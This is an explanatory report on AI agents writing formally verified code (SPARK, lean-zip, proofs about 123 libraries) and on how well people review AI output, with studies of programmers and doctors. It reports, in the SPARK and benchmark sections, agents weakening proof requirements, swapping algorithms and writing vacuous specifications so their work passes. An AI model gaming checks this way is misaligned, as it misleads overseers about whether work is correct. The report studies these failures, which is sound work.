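An agent starts with a standard or a description in ordinary language. It writes tests and contracts, then the code, and runs the tests and GNATprove. If a proof obligation fails, the agent has to work out whether the code is wrong, a contract is incomplete, or the solvers need an intermediate step. It then makes a change and tries again. The agent also has a file of advice on SPARK proofs, which it updates after each project.

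Philipp set the direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs for the agents. The first agent used GPT-5.5 and a later one used Claude Opus 4.8, with no noticeable change in quality.

The solvers could not prove a few obligations, including one about rearranging an 8-by-8 grid of bits in AES. The agent wrote proofs of these in Isabelle, and Isabelle's kernel checked them.

GNATprove covers all inputs, but only for the properties that somebody has stated or that SPARK checks automatically. The other layers cover less but can catch different faults:

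- Test vectors are inputs that standards bodies publish with the exact right outputs. An agent's misreading of the standard can't affect them.
- In interoperability tests, the new program communicates with an independent one, such as OpenSSH. This tests whole conversations rather than single routines.
- Timing tools look for signs that a program's running time depends on secret data.
- A human reviewer compares the contracts with the standard.

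Philipp ran about 1,600 tests. The agent sometimes weakened the proof requirement instead of fixing the fault, and human review caught this.

### Faults that the proofs could not catch

One step in FrodoKEM packs the bits of a message into a series of numbers. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest size of FrodoKEM but wrong for the larger ones. This mistake caused no run-time error, so GNATprove accepted the code. The code also passed the test vectors for the smallest size, and only the vectors for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

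GNATprove had proved only that the FrodoKEM code has no run-time errors, so the proof did not cover the encoding, although Philipp presents the mistake as a correct proof of a wrong specification. If the code had included a contract based on the standard, the mistake would have made a proof obligation fail. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications along with their documents, so that neither an agent nor a programmer has to translate the documents into specifications.

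The SSH fault was harder to notice. After two computers agree on a shared secret *K*, each computes its encryption keys by applying a hash function to four joined pieces of data. The standard and the agent's code put them in different orders:

| Version | Order of the four pieces |
|---|---|
| SSH standard | *K*, *H*, *X*, session identifier |
| Agent's code | *K*, *X*, *H*, session identifier |

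Here *H* is a fingerprint of the exchange so far, and *X* is a letter that distinguishes one key from another. GNATprove accepted the code because no contract specified the order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH also worked, since it depends on *H* but not on the finished keys, but the first encrypted packet failed to decrypt correctly. If Philipp had tested the program only against another copy of itself, the test would have passed because both copies would have made the same swap.

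A program can give the right answer every time and still leak a secret through how long it takes to run. Suppose a program compares a password with the correct one and stops at the first wrong character. An attacker can work out how many characters were right by timing the comparison. A proof of functional correctness covers only the result, so it can't rule out this leak.

Philipp therefore added two timing tools, TIMECOP and dudect, and required the agent's code to pass them. dudect runs a program many times and looks for statistical differences in its running time. Such tools can miss leaks that their tests don't trigger, so Philipp describes the timing as validated rather than proved. The report doesn't give an example of a leak they caught. It also lists no timing check for the quantum-resistant signatures, although signing uses a secret key.

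### When the agent writes the specification

Except for the hash map, the agents wrote both the contracts and the code. They also wrote many of the tests, which Philipp did not audit separately. A single misreading of a standard can therefore affect the code, the contracts and the tests. Philipp relied on human review, published test vectors and independent programs to catch such errors.

The vectors and the independent programs can miss faults that have no effect in normal use. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that had been promoted as formally verified. One was a missing check on the data a partner sends during an X25519 key agreement. An honest partner never sends data that fails this check, so an ordinary interoperability test would pass without it. Another was an overflow that made a library reuse a number meant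 to be used only once.

Nine of the thirteen vulnerabilities were in code that the proofs did not cover. Philipp's collection also has unproved code, including the source of random numbers and the code that opens network connections. GNATprove checks that the rest of the program uses these parts according to their contracts, but it does not check that the parts fulfil those contracts.

The trusted base also includes the tools. GNATprove analyzes the SPARK source text, but the computer runs machine code from a compiler that nobody has proved correct. GNATprove also translates the program into logical formulas, and an error in that translation could make a proof apply to a slightly different program. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports such mismatches in hax, which translates Rust programs into another language for proof.

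### A large saving from one comparison

ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model fees. Philipp compared FrodoKEM with similar work by a junior SPARK developer, who had needed about six weeks to write the code and prove that it had no run-time errors. Six weeks is about 240 working hours, and the agent needed about six hours of supervision, a ratio of 40 to 1. Including the time spent on review and on the file of advice lowers the ratio to about 20 to 1.

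The estimate rests on this single comparison, and a senior developer might have been much faster. It counts only people's time and leaves out the hours a computer needs for a full run of GNATprove. It also provides little evidence about functional correctness, because neither version of FrodoKEM had a proof of it. Still, the gap is so large that agents would probably save time even if the true ratio were much lower.

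The report has other limits. The same person supervised the agents, judged their work and described the results. The SSH, IKEv2 and Matrix programs are only prototypes. Philipp describes faults that some layer caught, but a fault that got past every layer would not appear in the report, so readers can't calculate a miss rate. The code and proofs are public, so other people can rerun GNATprove to confirm that the obligations hold, but this would not show that they are the right obligations.

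### Benchmarks with ready-made specifications

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met the specification. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers, as GNATprove does, while Lean requires the model to write out more of the proof. Most tasks involved a single function.

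The researchers also read a small sample of the successful solutions. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poorly translated from another language, so these proofs did not establish what the original author wanted.

Newer models can handle whole projects, with mixed results. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) contains 43 Lean projects with 2,705 human-reviewed specifications. Agents had 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it met all of them. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the projects. In the other 16, the code may violate any specification that the model didn't prove.

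Philipp's agents completed every module they attempted, one of them with the same model as in the benchmark. This is consistent with the benchmark results because most of the modules needed only a proof of no run-time errors, Philipp could give hints, and there was no 90-minute limit.

Ye and colleagues also found that agents sometimes replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one. In five such cases, the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithm. The new code was correct but less efficient, which was allowed because the specifications had no speed requirement.

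### Benchmarks where AI writes the specification

When a model chooses what to prove, its program can pass verification without being proved correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) followed an earlier team's method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for the HumanEval problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as whether they would finish running, but not whether they returned the right answer. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, so the model may have copied its form.

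Vempaty and colleagues then used their own system, which required every program to have a postcondition tied to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. A weak specification is one possible reason. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires the result to be at least 0, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets it. Errors in translating Dafny into Rust, or in the tests, could also explain some of the failures.

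The clearest evidence about specifications comes from Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, who added formal specifications to the 500 bug reports and requests in SWE-bench Verified. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 different kinds of help and ran the benchmark's usual tests on its fixes:

| What the agent had besides the issue and the code | Fixes that passed the tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
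| A prover, with the agent writing its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A prover and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover three different provers. The agent did no better with a prover than without one when it used its own specification, but it failed on about a third as many issues when it used a correct specification. Part of that gain came from learning where the fix belonged, though most of it remained after the researchers controlled for this.

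The correct specifications also contained information that a team with a new bug would not have, because an AI wrote them after seeing the human fix and the hidden tests. The researchers screened the specifications to make sure they didn't give the fix away. The result therefore shows how useful a good specification would be, but it does not show that a team could easily get one.

When the agent wrote specifications from the issue and the code alone, only 56% of them passed an audit by other AI models. Most were right about the functions they described. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out part of the behaviour the issue required. An agent can then prove one function correct while the bug remains in another. Among the specifications the agent wrote while fixing bugs, 92% failed the audit when the fix failed its tests, and 51% failed it when the fix passed.

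## A proved compression library and proofs about 123 open-source libraries

Even a correct specification may cover only part of the program that people run. Someone who opens a compressed file relies on the code that unpacks the data, the code that reads the file, and the system that supplies memory. In 2026, AI agents proved theorems about a new compression library and about compiled versions of many existing libraries. In both cases, working out what the theorems cover takes some care.

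### What lean-zip's main theorem covers

lean-zip is a compression library written in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, recounts that ten AI agents built it on their own as a version of zlib, a widely used library written in C. The agents also wrote the proofs, which Lean's kernel checked. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented the result to a university audience with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

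According to the main theorem, compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. Users need this guarantee most from a compression library, because a mistake here would destroy their files.

But the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't require the compressed data to follow the zlib format, so other programs might be unable to read it. lean-zip's other theorems, about the compression method and its checksums, narrow some of these gaps.

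The theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed. Its most important omission for security is files from other sources. A file from the internet may have been made by a different program, or crafted by an attacker to cause trouble, and the theorem would still be true if such a file made lean-zip run forever.

### A test with 105 million runs

In April 2026, the programmer behind the blog post had a Claude agent fuzz lean-zip, that is, run it on many automatically generated inputs to try to make it fail. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not believe the code was flawless and give up early.

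Claude ran 16 fuzzers on lean-zip for about 19 hours. They covered six of the library's entry points, including ZIP and tar extraction, and ran it 105.8 million times. Claude also used sanitizers and static analysers, and wrote 48 files by hand based on known attacks on zlib. None of this exposed a memory fault in lean-zip's own code.

This is a very good result for a compression library, but the Lean language probably accounts for much of it. Claude, which did not know the proofs existed, attributed the code's safety to Lean's type system. A Lean program without theorems might have done nearly as well. The tools also looked for crashes and memory faults, so they barely tested whether decompression restores the original data.

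The search did find two faults. One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that handles memory and files for compiled Lean programs. When a program requests memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. Sizes are 64-bit numbers, so the largest possible request is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Adding 24 to that number makes it wrap around to 23, as a car's odometer rolls over past its highest reading. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into that space. The extra data overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker can sometimes use to take over a program.

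A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this fault. Its header falsely listed the compressed size as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, and lean-zip's archive reader passed the number on without checking it. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

The other fault was in the archive reader. If the header gives a slightly less extreme size, such as several billion gigabytes, the number doesn't wrap around, but the program tries to allocate that much memory and crashes. The standard `unzip` program first compares the size in the header with the size of the file. If lean-zip had done the same, neither file would have caused harm, although the runtime fault would have remained for other Lean programs.

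### Whether the faults count against the proof

Some readers objected to the post's title because it suggests that Lean had accepted a false proof. Nobody found such a proof. The archive reader had no theorems, and the runtime is not part of lean-zip. Others replied that lean-zip is a verified program that did have bugs, which is what matters to the people who run it.

Both sides have a point because they are discussing different claims. The faults count against the broader claim that the program is safe on every input. They don't count against the theorem, which covers only one property, and only for data smaller than a gigabyte. De Moura (2026) gave another talk titled *Lean* in May, after the fuzzing test. It showed the theorem with its size limit and called the property "round-trip correctness", which is a much better description.

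The two faults also need different remedies. The developers could prove theorems about the archive reader, including one that it never requests more memory than the file justifies. More theorems about lean-zip would not have found the runtime fault, because such theorems rely on the runtime, which is part of the trusted base, to execute Lean code correctly.

CompCert, an older verified program, has a similar record. It is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code specifies. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) describes how researchers tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results.

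Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert's faults were in parts that its proof did not cover, such as the front end that reads the source code. By the end of the study, the researchers could not find any mistranslations by the latest version of CompCert.

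CompCert's record is better evidence for the value of proof than lean-zip's. Csmith tested for mistranslations, the kind of error CompCert's proof rules out, and it found many in ordinary compilers. The lean-zip test had no unverified version for comparison.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

lean-zip was a new program, written in a language designed for proofs. Most software is old and written in languages such as C. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs about existing libraries, which Claude had written in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

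The starting point was OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source software. People have written short test programs for each library. Each program has an entry-point function that takes a block of bytes and passes it to the library, for example as an image to decode. The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes and checks for crashes.

Such a test assumes only that the library should never crash, whatever bytes it receives, and contains no list of right answers. Anthropic and Theorem turned this assumption into a formal statement about the compiled program. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement is that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition in the code that stops the program if it is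 false). Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

Fuzzing can miss a fault that an attempted proof would expose. Suppose a program crashes only if a four-byte number in the file has one particular value. There are about 4.3 billion possible values, 40 times the number of runs in the lean-zip test, so a fuzzer that picks them at random may never try the right one. (Real fuzzers do better because they observe which parts of the program each input reaches.) A proof must show that the dangerous line is safe for every value that can reach it, so the attempt gets stuck at that line, which shows where the safeguard is missing.

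This method also avoids a problem with Philipp's agents and those in SWE-Proof, which wrote the specifications they then had to meet. Here, people had already decided what the fuzz tests should call and what should count as a failure, so Claude could not make a proof easier by choosing a weaker property. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the test, but one general rule, "no crash on any input", applies to every library.

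Assertions can make the property stronger. A fuzz test for a compression library could compress the input, decompress it and assert that the result equals the original. A proof that this test never fails would establish much the same property as lean-zip's main theorem, but for the compiled program.

### The size of the proofs and the bugs behind them

The proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries. They took a few weeks, whereas Anthropic says formal verification has historically required years of expert effort. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts their total length at 180 million lines, which is about 14 times that of the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian news site OpenNET, reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions,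 or 33 lines per instruction.

According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them. In libexpat, a library that reads XML files, certain inputs could overflow a buffer. Other bugs were logic errors. Hundreds of missed bugs is a large number for libraries that were already part of OSS-Fuzz, but calculating fuzzing's miss rate would also require the number of bugs it had caught over the years.

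If Claude patched a library before proving it, the theorem applies only to the patched version, and anyone still running the old one may have the bug. The theorem also doesn't rule out that the patch broke something else. A program that rejected every file as invalid would never crash, so a bad enough patch could make the proof easier. Each patch therefore needs the library's ordinary tests and a review by its maintainers, like any other AI-written bug fix.

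EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for the programs that needed no changes, where this concern doesn't arise, and has invited others to check them. It is also publishing the specifications of programs that Claude could not prove. The 239 entry points therefore include only Claude's successes. A failed attempt doesn't mean a program has a bug, since the proof may have been too hard.

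The same project included two proofs of stronger properties. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. This proof addresses compatibility with other programs, which lean-zip's main theorem does not cover.

In the other, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The description itself can be wrong, and the proof would not reveal that, so the researchers also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET describes the remaining differences, which affect up to about 850 programs, as known edge cases.

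### Which machine and which part of the library

The proofs about the 123 libraries concern compiled programs, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them, unlike the proofs about Philipp's SPARK programs. But these programs were compiled for RISC-V processors. Most phones and computers use ARM or x86 processors, so their users run different machine code from the code the proofs cover.

A proof for RISC-V is still good evidence about the source code, because many faults would appear on any processor, but some depend on the processor. For example, a C variable of type `char` normally holds values from 0 to 255 on RISC-V Linux, but from −128 to 127 on x86 Linux. Suppose a program stores a byte from a file in a `char` and uses it as a position in a table with 256 entries. The byte 200 means position 200 on RISC-V, but on x86 it means position −56, which is before the start of the table. The RISC-V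 version could have a valid proof of safety while the x86 version reads memory it shouldn't.

Proofs for x86 are harder because its instruction set is more complicated to model, but they are possible. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete 64-bit x86 program running as a Linux process. The proof includes the parts of the standard C library built into the program. The companies believe it is the first published proof of its kind.

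The RISC-V proofs also rely on a model of a computer with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. The model runs a single thread, or one sequence of instructions at a time, so the proofs can't rule out faults that occur when two threads use the same data, the kind of problem that let vinext mix up users whose requests overlapped. The model also assumes that the hardware works correctly and that the program is one self-contained file, while many real programs load shared libraries when they start.

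Finally, a proof about an entry point doesn't cover the whole library. A fuzz test calls some of a library's functions, in an order and with settings its author chose. An application may call other functions or use other settings, and the theorem doesn't apply to those calls.

### Reading a claim that software is verified

The word "verified" means little until a reader knows which property somebody proved, for which code, on which inputs and for which machine. The answers differ a great deal among these projects:

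| Project | Property | Code | Inputs | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip's main theorem | decompression returns the original data | the compression and decompression functions | data under 1 GB | Lean's compiler and runtime |
| CompCert | compiled programs behave like their source | the proved translation steps | valid C programs | the formal models of C and of the processor |
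| Anthropic and Theorem | no crash, memory error or failed assertion | 239 entry points, as compiled for RISC-V | files under 64 MB | the model of the processor and of Linux |

None of these is strictly stronger than the others. lean-zip's theorem covers whether the output is correct, but it relies on the runtime working correctly. The RISC-V proofs include the machine code but don't establish that the output is correct, so a library that decoded every image as a black square would pass.

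Telling which code a proof covers can be harder than it looks. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into Lean and look for faults. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. But the proofs are about the Lean translation, which can differ from the original program. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue that AI has moved the difficult part from writing proofs to choosing the formal model and the specification.

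### From an application to a chip

Another project tried to connect proofs across every layer, from a program down to the processor. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing five AI agents for five weeks using ordinary consumer subscriptions. The agents produced a compiler, a small system for switching between tasks and a RISC-V processor, and Hickey sent the chip design for manufacture. Lean's kernel checked the proofs, and no person reviewed them. Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, concentrated on the designs and the theorem statements.

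To make the theorems easier to review, the agents restated each specification in simpler terms and proved in Lean that the original implies the simpler version. For lean-zip, a simpler version might be that any file under one megabyte is unchanged after being compressed at the default level and decompressed. Everything in the simpler version has therefore been proved, though it may leave out some of what the original specification covers.

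The agents also kept a log of errors that they or the kernel caught in the mathematical part of the work. Between 7 and 20 July 2026, its numbering reached 256. The errors included outdated citations, measurements cited for broader claims than they supported, and mistakes in the formal statements. No incorrect proof entered the project's records over the same period, but the kernel is designed to guarantee that. The log is therefore more useful as a record of other errors, though it can't show how many went uncaught.

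The checks were stronger at some layers than at others. Lean's kernel checked the step from the specification to the parts of the chip design that the agents generated from Lean. For the later steps, Hickey used automatic solvers that compare two descriptions of a circuit, because no general tool could import such descriptions into Lean. Most of the processor also did not come from Lean. In the version he submitted in August, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) came from checked Lean code, and the other 614 came from hardware code that the agents had written directly. Hickey revised the design before manufacture and doesn't give this breakdown for the final chip.

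## People who approve AI output: programmers, doctors and lawyers

Most AI output comes without a proof that it is correct, and often the last check is a person who reads and approves it. A reviewer can notice problems that no automatic check looks for. Maintainers turned down many AI bug fixes that had passed every test, and human review caught Philipp's agents weakening a proof requirement. But people get tired, run out of time and trust things that look right, so their miss rate varies much more than a compiler's.

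### Two early experiments on programmers

In 2022, two groups of researchers tested whether programmers write less secure code with an AI assistant, and they came to different conclusions. Both used versions of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI that shares its name with the company's later coding agent.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short tasks involving security. Of these, 33 had the assistant and 14 did not, and everyone could search the internet. The table shows the share who wrote a secure solution:

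| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The paper overstates its evidence when it says that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". None of the five tasks shows a statistically significant difference after adjusting for the participants' backgrounds and the number of comparisons. The overall difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

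The results on confidence were more consistent. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to have the insecure answers. One participant got code for signing messages from the assistant and wrote tests for it. The tests checked whether signing worked but not whether the method was safe, and the participant submitted the code once it passed.

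In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found little difference in security between code that students wrote with an AI assistant and code they wrote without one. They asked students to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, and 58 submitted code. The assisted group produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the other group. In the assisted group's code, 63% of the bugs were in parts that people had written and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted.

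The two studies agree on C, where neither found a clear disadvantage to using an assistant. Many serious faults in C are memory errors, which students often make without an assistant. The Python and JavaScript tasks depended more on facts that the instructions left out, such as which encryption library is safe. A programmer who doesn't know these facts can still write a program that works perfectly. Some people who solved the folder task securely had come across the relevant rule while searching the internet, and Perry and colleagues suggest that people with an assistant may search less. The two weeks that Sandoval and colleagues gave their students may also have mattered.

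Both assistants are long out of date, but the problem persists. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) tested 44 professional developers with and without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody wrote a fully secure program either way, even though the researchers had told them security would count. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), most of the 14 developers said they did not fully trust AI with security. But when they worked with it, none mentioned security in their first request, and only two noticed a security problem that the task had not pointed out.

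### How many planted faults reviewers find

These experiments evaluated the finished code, so they can't separate the AI's mistakes from people's failure to catch them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured that failure directly by planting faults. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a fault but passed the checks.

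The researchers had told the participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but the participants still fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that the checks had missed, leaving 43 (61%) unfixed. In 34 of those 43 cases, the participant rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had made some effort to check. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty program ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The 71 cases ended as follows:

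| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that showed the fault, but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the fault, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

Beginners fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The faults varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so 61% is not a general miss rate for human reviewers. Professionals reviewing their own projects might do better, but they would face much longer programs.

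In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The reviewers looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but their eye movements were no more thorough. The researchers did not measure how many faults the reviewers found.

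A label can also make people distrust good code. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four security holes. AI had written both fixes, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one of them. Most participants ignored this, but some seem to have switched to the supposedly human fix. Suspicion of AI doesn't help a reviewer distinguish a good fix from a bad one when both come from AI.

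### The time that checking takes

Careful review takes time, which reduces what the AI saves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR in which 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

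The developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects have strict standards, so the trial shows how much time people spend on checking when they take it seriously.

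The slowdown found in the first trial is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new ones. Neither estimate rules out a small slowdown. The true saving was probably larger, because 30–50% of the developers kept some tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI. METR considers the new data unreliable for this reason. The follow-up doesn't report how much time developers spent checking AI output.

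Developers now often review code they had almost no part in writing. *SWE-chat* (2026) examined real sessions with coding agents and found that in 41% of cases the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) surveyed developers about tools that suggest their next edit. Although 81% had noticed security problems in the suggestions, only 12% explicitly checked suggestions for security, and 32% said they only skimmed them or rarely looked closely.

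### More changes than people can read

Suppose a reviewer receives 20 changes a week and needs half an hour for each, or 10 hours a week. If AI raises the number of changes by 25% and each takes 20% longer to read, reviewing them all with the same care takes 15 hours. A reviewer who still has only 10 hours must either read faster or leave a third of the changes unread. If they approve the unread changes and miss 40% of the faulty ones they do read, the share of faulty changes they approve rises from 40% to 60%.

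Something like this seems to be happening. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers. As their teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review took more than five times as long, and the number of incidents per pull request more than tripled. Pull requests merged without any review rose by 31%. Teams with disciplined habits fared no better. Faros sells products to software teams, as Osmani points out, and a comparison over time can't show that AI caused all of this. We also can't tell how common unreviewed merges are without knowing the level before the 31% rise.

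A survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, published by LeadDev in November 2026, had similar results. According to a report on the technology news site VentureBeat (Kerner, 2026), half of the respondents said that the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown in size. Asked about the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, 45% named review capacity. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so benefits from this finding.

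Manual review is still nominally the norm, since 82% of respondents said that developers review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the purpose of the changes without understanding every detail, and another 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. This last group's review adds almost nothing, because automated checks have usually covered the same things already. Only 22% said that their organization tracks the defects that reach users, so most of these organizations can't know how many faults their reviewers miss.

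### When AI reviews AI code

One response to the backlog is to have AI review the code. In the LeadDev survey, 47% said that their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents in public projects up to April 2026 and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. The two figures don't conflict, because the survey asked about whole organizations and the 8.8% is a share of individual pull requests. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not detect every AI review, and they did not look for human ones.

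Of the pull requests with an AI review, 84% had one from the same product that wrote the code. The share depends heavily on the product:

| Product that wrote the code | Share of its AI-reviewed pull requests that the same product reviewed |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 96% |
| Devin | 77% |
| OpenAI Codex | 54% |
| Claude Code | almost none |

An AI reviewer is more likely to repeat the AI author's misreading if both come from the same product, and different products may still run on the same model.

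An AI reviewer can also miss a fault because the code doesn't contain the information needed to recognize it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted faults that break the conventions of a particular field. In one program, aircraft maintenance became due only when both the flight hours and the number of flights had reached their limits, but reaching either limit should have been enough. The code looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know the rule. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the fault and the model. Each experiment used only five programs, so the range is more informative than an average.

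In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This removes false alarms, but it can't catch faults the tool missed.

### Doctors and drafted replies

More than 100 health systems use AI to help staff answer patients' online messages. Typically, a model drafts a reply, and a doctor edits it before sending it. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and co-authors gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 of these drafts to review. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four contained a serious error:

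- One misspelt the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Since the doctors edited drafts rather than rejecting them, all 18 replies went out, and the review lowered the share of faulty replies only from 22% to about 15%. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

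The last two errors are especially hard to catch by reading the draft. Accurate general advice about a stomach virus can still be dangerous for this child. To notice the problem, the doctor has to read the patient's message and consider a diagnosis independently. Only five of the 20 did so successfully.

This small simulation involved no real patients, and the doctors did not know the people they were writing to. It also doesn't show how often the same doctors would make such mistakes when writing their own replies. The result is still worrying because these were experts doing a familiar task.

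In everyday use, doctors and other staff ignore most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. An unused draft can't harm a patient, but reading it still takes time. The AI wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which concluded that editing AI-drafted replies may take longer than writing new ones.

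### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have a much easier way to check for one common AI error, invented court rulings complete with names and case numbers. A lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database in a minute or two, and an invented one won't be there. This is safer than looking up a software package, because an attacker can't register an invented ruling the way they can register an invented package name. The lookup doesn't show that a genuine ruling supports the lawyer's argument, so someone still has to read it.

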